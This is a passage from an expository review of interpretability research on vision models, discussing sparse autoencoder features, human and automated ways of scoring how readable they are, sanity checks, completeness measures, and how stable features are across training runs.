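| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The supervised models learned to predict labels, CLIP and SigLIP learned from pictures with captions, and the two DINO models learned from pictures alone. ViT-B scored higher on pointing, plausibility and agreement than all four of these newer models, which are about the same size. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest pointing and agreement scores, so people's confidence that they understand a feature is a poor guide to whether they do.

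These tasks are close to the tests of prediction and agreement that a semantic feature should pass. They also partly test whether the model uses the feature, because the researchers selected features that contributed to a classifier's score.

The pointing task scores clicks against a heatmap. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with a second heatmap method, ViT-B still came first (73.8) and SigLIP came last (57.8). But ViT-S fell from second place to fourth, behind DINOv3 and CLIP, so among the supervised models only ViT-B's advantage held under both methods. The plausibility score has a similar weakness because CLIP judges descriptions of its own features. However, six other judges ranked the same models first and last among the five of equal size, and SigLIP, one of those judges, gave its own features the lowest score.

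The main experiment didn't include the models' original units, so it can't show how much the autoencoders helped. In a pilot, 80 of DINOv2's original units averaged an interpretability score of 0.56, compared with 0.71 for DINOv2's sparse features on the pointing task. The figures may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that sparse features are easier to understand than the original units.

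### What goes with readable features

Features that respond in a small area were easier to understand than features that respond over much of the picture. Colin and colleagues measured this with a formula that compares two ways of adding up the n values x in a heatmap:

H = (√n − Σ|x| / √Σx²) / (√n − 1)

With four cells, a map of 1, 1, 1, 1 has H = 0, a map of 1, 1, 0, 0 has H ≈ 0.59, and a map of 1, 0, 0, 0 has H = 1. Across the six models, average H correlated with pointing (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). This makes sense, because someone who sees half a picture highlighted has to guess what the highlighted areas have in common. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on pointing.

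Models that sort the world into broad categories as people do also had more readable features. One such broad judgment is whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. On one collection of these judgments, agreement with people correlated with the three scores at about 0.85. On a second, the correlations were between 0.6 and 0.71 and were not statistically significant. Matching people on fine distinctions, such as how similar two butterfly species are, made no detectable difference to readability.

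Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between the three interpretability scores and how well the models perform. They conclude that capability and interpretability are largely unrelated, but six models are too few to support that. With six models, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.81 in size to be significant, so the study would miss all but very strong links. The three scores' correlations with ImageNet accuracy ranged from −0.48 to −0.60, and those with accuracy at outlining objects ranged from −0.54 to −0.77. All six correlations are negative, which is consistent with more capable models being harder to interpret. On a third benchmark, which tests whether a model can tell which patches belong to the same object, the correlations were near zero.

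The links that did reach significance have the same weakness. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that locality and agreement with people's broad categories may go together, so comparing six models can't show which of them matters. A better test would be to train two models that differ only in whether training rewards local features.

### Letting AI models name the features

Participants in the describing task covered about 300 features per model. Naming all 7,680 would take far more work, so researchers increasingly have AI models do it. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted a method from research on language models, which also scores each name:

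1. A program finds the ten photographs that activate a feature most and divides each into 16 squares. A captioning model describes the textures, shapes and colours in every square.
2. For five of the photographs, a language model sees the captions and the feature's activation in each square, on a scale from 0 to 10. It proposes what the feature responds to.
3. The language model then gets this explanation and the captions of ten more photographs, namely the other five and five random ones. It predicts the feature's activation in every square.
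4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

An explanation such as "branches" scores well only if squares with branches have high activations and other squares have low ones. The method therefore tests whether the explanation predicts activations in new pictures, not just whether it sounds right. Shuffling the captions reduced the score to about zero.

People also did the task for two features that seem to respond to branches and water. The language model scored 0.66 and 0.88, and people averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Across 14 photographs, the model's and people's scores had a correlation of 0.62, but with so few photographs the true value could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

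Chiaburu and colleagues then scored three types of autoencoder, each trained on three networks and three collections of photographs. The average naming scores of the 27 combinations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, even though the autoencoders reconstructed between 89% and 99% of the variation in the activations. The naming score did not correlate strongly with any of the usual quality measures, including the monosemanticity score, which measures how closely the pictures that activate a feature resemble each other. A developer who picks the best autoencoder by one measure could therefore easily choose one that is poor by another.

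The captioning method could partly explain the low scores, because the captions leave out visual detail and a fixed grid can cut a beak in half. Many of these autoencoders were also hardly sparse. In one type, about half of all features were active at once, and in another about a fifth, compared with 0.5% in the study by Colin and colleagues. The third type had fewer than 1% active, and its naming scores averaged 0.35, compared with 0.26 and 0.08 for the other two. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the measures disagree than that sparse features are unreadable.

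An easier test gives better results. Wesp and colleagues had an AI model describe 100 features from each of two networks, choosing features whose top images tended to show the same organs. In a separate run, the model ranked five descriptions by how well they fitted the same images. It put the right one first for 83 features of DINOv3 and 70 of the medical network, compared with the 20 expected from guessing. But the four wrong descriptions came from randomly chosen features, so some choices may have been as easy as telling an abdomen from a knee. The model also saw no new images, so the test doesn't show whether a description predicts which other images activate the feature.

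Even if a name predicts a feature perfectly, the network may not use that feature. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this point about features whose top images look alike and cites earlier work that recommends changing a feature and observing the effect on the output.

### Autoencoders with random parts

If these scores measure what an autoencoder has learned, one that has learned very little should score badly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

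First, they made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, as in real networks. Four types of autoencoder each captured about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three found only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, which keeps the K largest values for each example, found 43%. Nearly all the features the autoencoders found were common ones. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for hidden faults, because a rule that applies to few cases may depend on a rare feature.

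When all the features were equally common, the fourth type found 99.9% of them, while the other types found almost none. Colin and colleagues used this fourth type, so the worst of these results may not apply to their features.

In the second test, on language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with versions whose directions started at random and then either stayed fixed or could move only a limited distance. The table shows results for one type of autoencoder on one layer.

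| | Fully trained | Directions kept near their random start | Directions fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Accuracy of the best single feature at detecting a concept | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Success at editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

Automatic naming worked almost equally well for the fully trained version and the version kept near its random start. A language model named each feature, and a second model used the name to judge which of 100 passages activate the feature. The second model was right 90% of the time for the fully trained version and 88% for the other.

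The directions that stayed "near" their random starting points could still move considerably, however. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point, which allows them to turn by about 37 degrees. A direction can then be a combination of 0.8 times the random start and 0.6 times something learned. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random start is almost at right angles to any real feature, so the combination can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. Colin and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as a match when they compared autoencoders with each other. The version with restricted movement may therefore have learned a good deal, while the one with fully fixed directions was clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the scores and not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

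Their evidence on images is limited. They compared trained and untrained autoencoders for CLIP by looking at photographs that triggered rarely active features. In two of the four layers, some trained features had clearer meanings, but in the other two, many were ambiguous.

Good reconstruction is not evidence that features are meaningful. Wesp and colleagues trained autoencoders on a network with random weights, and these reconstructed up to 91.5% of the variation, about as much as for the trained medical network. But the features gave an AUC of at most 0.65 for recognising anatomy, and their top images had much less in common than those for the trained network.

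### Checking features against labels and edited pictures

For images, the best evidence that sparse autoencoders find something real comes from labelled concepts. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 features on CLIP's and DINOv2's whole-image outputs. They used the bird photographs with labelled attributes and everyday scenes from the COCO collection, whose labels name objects.

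For each label, a program looks for up to three features, at least one of which is active in the pictures with the label and none of which is active in the others. It allows several because an autoencoder may split one attribute into kinds, such as broad stripes and fine stripes. Longer lists of features produce more matches by chance, so the researchers subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

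A feature could still match an attribute by detecting something that accompanies it, as when the "wheel" detector of Farhadi and colleagues picked up metal. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to change one thing in a picture, such as a bird's belly from plain to striped, and checked the results by hand. If the matched features are right, the one for "striped" should switch on and the one for "plain" should switch off. The score adds the net share of pairs in which the first switches on to the net share in which the second switches off. If these shares are 40% and 30%, the score is 0.7.

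Trained autoencoders scored well above zero on these edits, while untrained ones and random activations scored close to zero. The monosemanticity score differed little among the three, although any measure of meaning should separate trained autoencoders from the other two.

Longer lists did not reliably give more meaningful features. On birds, the type that keeps the K largest values matched the labels best with 2,048 features, but its response to the edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, three of the four types responded less well to edits at the largest sizes, even though their match to the labels kept improving or levelled off. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. Every type also scored well below simple detectors trained on the labels, so much of the labelled information was in the networks' outputs but not in any small group of sparse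 features.

The best size in this study may not suit an autoencoder trained on patches from a million varied photographs. The method also counts only labelled concepts, and the bird edits covered just 45 attributes.

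## Whether a small, complete and stable set of features exists

Sparse final layers, concept bottlenecks and sparse autoencoders all fall short of a small semantic set that explains an existing network, and it is tempting to think that a better method would recover one. That hope combines four premises:

1. **Existence.** Some small set of semantic features contains what the task needs.
2. **Completeness.** The network's behaviour depends on those features and on little else.
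3. **Uniqueness.** No very different set would do equally well.
4. **Recovery.** A method can find the set.

Each premise can fail while others hold. Twenty features in a field guide may be enough to tell apart every bird species in a region, but a network trained on photographs of those birds may rely on faint textures instead. If only uniqueness fails, two researchers can each produce a good list of features for the same network, and the lists can have little in common.

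### Measuring completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a measure of how much a set of concepts accounts for. Each concept is a direction in the network's activations. A program scores how strongly each part of a picture points in that direction and sets low scores to zero. A small extra network then tries to rebuild the activations from the scores alone, and the original network's remaining layers classify the result. The measure is

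completeness = (accuracy from the concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing)

Suppose a network recognises 50 kinds of animal with 90% accuracy, and predictions from its concept scores alone are 80% accurate. Random guessing gives 2%, so completeness is (80 − 2) / (90 − 2), or about 0.89.

Completeness can stay at zero until the last concept is added. Yeh and colleagues describe a model that answers "yes" when an odd number of its concepts are present, where each is present half the time. Someone who knows every concept but one can only guess the answer, so completeness is zero, and adding the last concept raises it to one. Real networks are probably less extreme, but a method that tests concepts one at a time could miss a combination like this.

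They also used the measure to search for concepts, adding a term that favours concepts whose best-matching image patches look alike. In artificial pictures where only five of 15 shapes determined the labels, people who looked at the patches identified all five. With four other methods, people identified an average of 2.8 to 3.9 shapes, though only eight people tested each method. For photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the researchers asked for 70 concepts and had 53 left after removing near-duplicates. One of these matched patches of grass and mattered for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

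A high completeness score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula compares both accuracies with the correct labels. If the network gets 100 of 1,000 pictures wrong and the version rebuilt from concepts gets a different 100 wrong, completeness is exactly 1. Yet the two disagree on 200 pictures, and the concepts explain none of the network's mistakes. Comparing the two sets of predictions directly would solve this problem, but only for the pictures in the test. If 50 of 10,000 test X-rays have a hospital's stamp on them, leaving the stamp out of the list of concepts lowers agreement by at most half a percentage point. The same limit applies to the 50-feature networks that kept most of their accuracy on ImageNet.

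A complete set also doesn't have to be semantic. The extra network can use anything the scores contain, including leaked information. It also gets a separate score for each concept in each part of the picture, so 53 concepts on a 7 by 7 grid would give it 2,597 numbers. Yeh and colleagues point out that when a set scores high on completeness but makes no sense to people, the network may be relying on something hard to explain.

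Researchers usually measure how much of the variation in a model's activations a sparse autoencoder's features reconstruct. The autoencoders that Colin and colleagues trained on six vision models reconstructed between 71% and 90%. These percentages don't show how much of the models' behaviour the features miss, since the missing variation can affect the predicted class far more or less than its size suggests.

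### Forty-nine dimensions of human judgment

The best evidence that a small set of semantic features can exist comes from human judgments. In 2020, Hebart and colleagues derived 49 dimensions from odd-one-out tasks, in which a person sees three objects and picks the one that fits least.

A program can turn such choices into dimensions by giving each object a strength on every dimension. It measures the similarity of two objects by multiplying their strengths on each dimension and adding the products. Suppose the dimensions are "animal" and "metal", with a robin and a canary at (2, 0) and a spoon at (0, 2). The two birds have a similarity of 4, and the spoon has a similarity of 0 to each, so the program picks the spoon as the odd one out. It adjusts the strengths until its choices match people's.

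*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) used a related approach to compare people with deep networks. Many of the networks' dimensions were interpretable and seemed to describe both visual and semantic properties. But visual dimensions dominated in the networks, while semantic dimensions dominated in people. The networks' dimensions also only approximated the human ones and were less consistent than one would expect if each captured a single property.

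So a list of a few dozen dimensions can account for a good deal of human judgment, which supports the premise that a small set of features exists for that kind of judgment. It is much weaker evidence that the set is complete, since the networks seem to organise the same objects differently. The task is also coarse, because people can see that a cowbird has more in common with a robin than with a spoon without knowing the colour of its eye, a detail that a bird classifier needs.

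### Few dimensions, but no meaningful axes

Another argument for a small set is geometric. Photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so describing them might take far fewer than 150,528 numbers. The smallest count that is enough is called the intrinsic dimension.

Pictures of a single white dot on a black background vary in only two ways, however many pixels they have, so their intrinsic dimension is two. The dot's distances from the left and top edges are a natural choice for the two numbers. Their sum and difference would work just as well, and so would the dot's distance and angle from one corner, or a scrambled pair that nobody could interpret. The intrinsic dimension is the number of features we need, but it doesn't determine which ones to use. The imaginary cardinal classifier with five mixtures of pixels had the same problem.

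The number of features can be much larger than the intrinsic dimension, just as people have dozens of colour words even though three numbers can describe a colour. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained an autoencoder with 2,000 features. The features' directions had an "effective rank" of 310, which roughly means they were spread over 310 independent directions, but a reader would still have to learn all 2,000 features.

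### Why a round cloud has no natural axes

Suppose the pictures in a collection vary in two ways, the size of an object, s, and its brightness, b. The two vary independently, with the same bell-shaped spread around zero. If we plot every picture as a point, we get a round cloud, which looks the same from every direction. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

u = (s + b) / √2, v = (b − s) / √2

The new quantities are also independent and have the same spread. Either pair can be calculated from the other, so a picture with s = 3 and b = 4 has u ≈ 4.95 and v ≈ 0.71. If a network's score is 2s + b, it is also about 2.12u − 0.71v, and both formulas give 10 for this picture. The formulas describe the same behaviour, but the first uses size and brightness, while the second uses two mixtures of them that have no names. A method given only the points has no basis for choosing one pair over the other.

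In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved that this problem is general when a method learns without labels. According to Fel and colleagues' summary of the theorem, an autoencoder's features are not guaranteed to match the concepts behind the data unless its built-in assumptions suit how the data arose. They consider the theorem relevant to sparse autoencoders too, because the proof doesn't depend on the kind of data.

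The theorem still allows success, because sparsity is an assumption of this kind. If each picture contains either a beak or a wheel and never both, the points form a cross instead of a round cloud. Every picture then needs one feature on the original axes but two on axes turned by 45 degrees, so a method that prefers few active features will choose the original axes. A different constraint can play a similar role in the odd-one-out model. Rotating all the objects together leaves their similarities unchanged but makes some strengths negative, and the model can be restricted to strengths that are not negative.

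Labels can also help single out one set of features, as can the classifier itself, which Yeh and colleagues used to guide their search. It is uncertain whether the sparsity assumption holds. Chiaburu and colleagues argue that sparse directions need not match human concepts. If they are right, sparsity could single out a set of features that isn't meaningful to people.

### Training the same autoencoder twice

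If a network had one natural set of features, two autoencoders trained on it should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on language models. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of a small model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They then matched the features of one autoencoder to those of the other twice, once by the directions that detect features and once by the directions that rebuild the activations, each time making the average similarity as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

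The two autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on a larger language model, shared 30%. The researchers also trained seven more autoencoders on the small model. On average, about 35% of each autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight, for a total of roughly 100,000 features found only once.

Many of the unshared features were understandable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but its partner in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10. On average, features that turned up in more of the autoencoders had better descriptions. The features that responded most rarely were the least likely to be shared. The overlap increased with longer training and decreased when the autoencoders had longer lists of features. Paulo and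 Belrose conclude that a list of features is a useful way to divide up the activations, but that people shouldn't treat it as a complete inventory of what the model uses.

Vision models have a similar problem. Fel and colleagues trained autoencoders with 2,000 features on DINOv2 four times, changing only the random start, and measured the average similarity of the paired features.

| Method | Variation reconstructed | Average similarity between runs |
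|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with a penalty on total strength | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| Autoencoder that keeps the K largest values | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Convex matrix factorization, an older method | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 |

As a first approximation, they take 0.54 to mean that half the features return in a new run and half are replaced. The same average could arise if every feature changed moderately. But in the language models, Paulo and Belrose found two distinct groups of features, one with close matches and one with poor matches, which makes the first reading more plausible.

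The researchers designed the archetypal autoencoder in the last row themselves. It builds each feature's direction as a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to one, whereas an ordinary autoencoder can use any direction. Since a dataset has too many activations to mix, the program first groups them into 32,000 clusters and averages the cluster centres instead. The relaxed version lets each direction differ slightly from the average.

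The result is impressive because stability improves with almost no loss of reconstruction. But runs can also agree because of the method itself, just as a program that always printed the same 2,000 words would be perfectly stable. In the researchers' outline of the code, each feature's direction starts at a cluster centre, so runs with the same clusters begin with identical directions.

Fel and colleagues therefore also tested whether the features matched real objects. They made 12 collections of collages, each showing four objects out of a known set of 9 to 20, and gave each autoencoder exactly as many features as there were objects. For each object, they measured how accurately the best single feature indicated whether it was in the picture. The archetypal autoencoders' features were right about 95% of the time and the ordinary ones' about 81%. With 20 objects, a feature that never activates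 would be right 80% of the time, so the ordinary autoencoders may have found very little in the larger sets. The archetypal design does seem to recover real objects, at least when the number of features is set to the number of objects, but nobody knows that number for ImageNet.

Colin and colleagues got higher figures for ordinary autoencoders. They trained a second autoencoder for each of their six vision models, and between 50% (CLIP) and 84% (DINOv2) of the original features had a match in it. Their test was easier to pass, since it required a similarity of only 0.5 and allowed several features to match the same one. The features that reappeared were not noticeably more readable, since people could point to them about as well as to the full set, with differences of at most 3.3 points out of 100.

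Good performance also does not guarantee that a sparse autoencoder's features will be reproducible, according to the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

Two different lists of features can both be accurate, much as two maps can divide the same country into different regions. This may not matter to someone who wants to understand a particular feature, but it matters a lot to someone checking whether a network uses a forbidden cue, because the cue's absence from one list is weak evidence that the network ignores it. Rare features are unstable, which weakens that evidence further.

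### Small sets for single decisions

Explaining a single decision takes fewer features than explaining a whole model. One can define a small explanation as a set of features that determines the prediction but would no longer do so if any feature were removed.

*OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) calculates such sets for the last layer of a network whose unit values all lie between 0 and 1. The method keeps some units at their actual values and gives the others the values least favorable to the predicted class. If the predicted class still scores higher than every other class, the kept units are sufficient.

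Suppose "cardinal" beats "robin" when

−1 + 2 · crest + 2 · beak − 0.5 · snow > 0

and all three features have the value 1. If we keep only the crest, the worst case is a beak of 0 and snow of 1, which gives −1 + 2 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the crest is sufficient. By the same calculation, so is the beak. The program starts with all the features and removes any that it can do without. If it tries the beak first, it ends up with the crest, and if it tries the crest first, it ends up with the beak. Hoarau and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on this order. Their guarantee is exact, but it applies to units that need not mean anything to people, and most modern networks don't limit their units to a fixed range.

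*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* looks for minimal sets of named concepts. It uses CLIP to turn words into directions, then erases all the concepts outside a candidate set from a picture's activations and checks whether the prediction stays the same. For one photograph of a ship, "harbour" alone was enough to keep the prediction. The sets usually contain eight concepts or fewer, partly because one of the three search methods stops at two.

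Each sufficient set is short, but there are many of them. For photographs that a ResNet-18 correctly recognised as cars, one combination of methods found an average of 548 sufficient sets per photograph. For satellite pictures of lakes that another network mistook for pasture, it found over 10,000. The most common sets also depended on how the program erased concepts. For cars, "taxi" was among the best explanations with one method and "civic" with another. Some sets are odd, such as "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea" for ships.

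The sets are also only approximately sufficient. A sufficient set should guarantee the prediction whichever other concepts are present, but the program checks only the case in which all the others are removed. When the researchers put random concepts back, the prediction stayed the same between 53% and 99% of the time, depending on the network and the class.

The paper's results for whole groups of photographs are more encouraging. In each of the four cases it examines most closely, such as correctly recognised cars, five or fewer sets of concepts were enough to cover every photograph analysed under at least one method of erasing concepts. Many other sets applied to only a few photographs. However, the analysis includes only photographs whose prediction changed when the program erased the entire vocabulary. For CLIP, erasing a vocabulary of 150 concepts changed the prediction for at least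 three quarters of the photographs, so up to a quarter of the decisions may rest on something outside the vocabulary.

The paper counts sets, so it doesn't show how many different concepts appear across all the pictures. That number could be large even if each decision needs only a few concepts. The vocabularies cap it at 150 to 300, but each network had only ten classes to distinguish. In the study by Colin and colleagues, which used ImageNet's 1,000 classes, three features per photograph produced a long list.

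### Rare cases and narrow tasks

Rare features are the main reason to expect a long list. Suppose a collection of pictures has 50 common features, each present in a tenth of the pictures, and 5,000 rare ones, each present in one picture in 10,000. The pictures then have an average of five common features and 0.5 rare ones, so a list of the 50 common features would cover 91% of all feature occurrences. But if the features occur independently, about 39% of the pictures contain at least one rare feature, and the list would describe those pictures incompletely.

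These numbers are invented, and a rare feature doesn't always affect the decision. But the features that matter most for safety are often rare, like asthma among pneumonia patients, and nobody can tell which rare features are harmless without looking at them.

Few people need to interpret a model of everything. A hospital that grades knee X-rays doesn't need features for beaks or fire engines. Koh and colleagues' knee model, which matched an ordinary network using only ten named concepts, is probably the best evidence that a small semantic set can be enough for a task. But it had unusual advantages, because doctors already grade knees by a short list of concepts, and the researchers trained the network to use that list instead of looking for one in an existing network.

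Having few classes doesn't make a task narrow. The network that separated huskies from wolves had only two classes, but it used the background, and there are countless backgrounds. A short list of features is plausible when the pictures vary little and the network can't use anything outside the list. X-rays from one hospital may meet the first condition until the hospital buys a new scanner. To check whether ten concepts are still enough, the hospital could run the concept model and an ordinary network on scans from the new machine and on scans of the kinds of patients who were rare in the training data, then have a radiologist look at every scan on which the two disagree.
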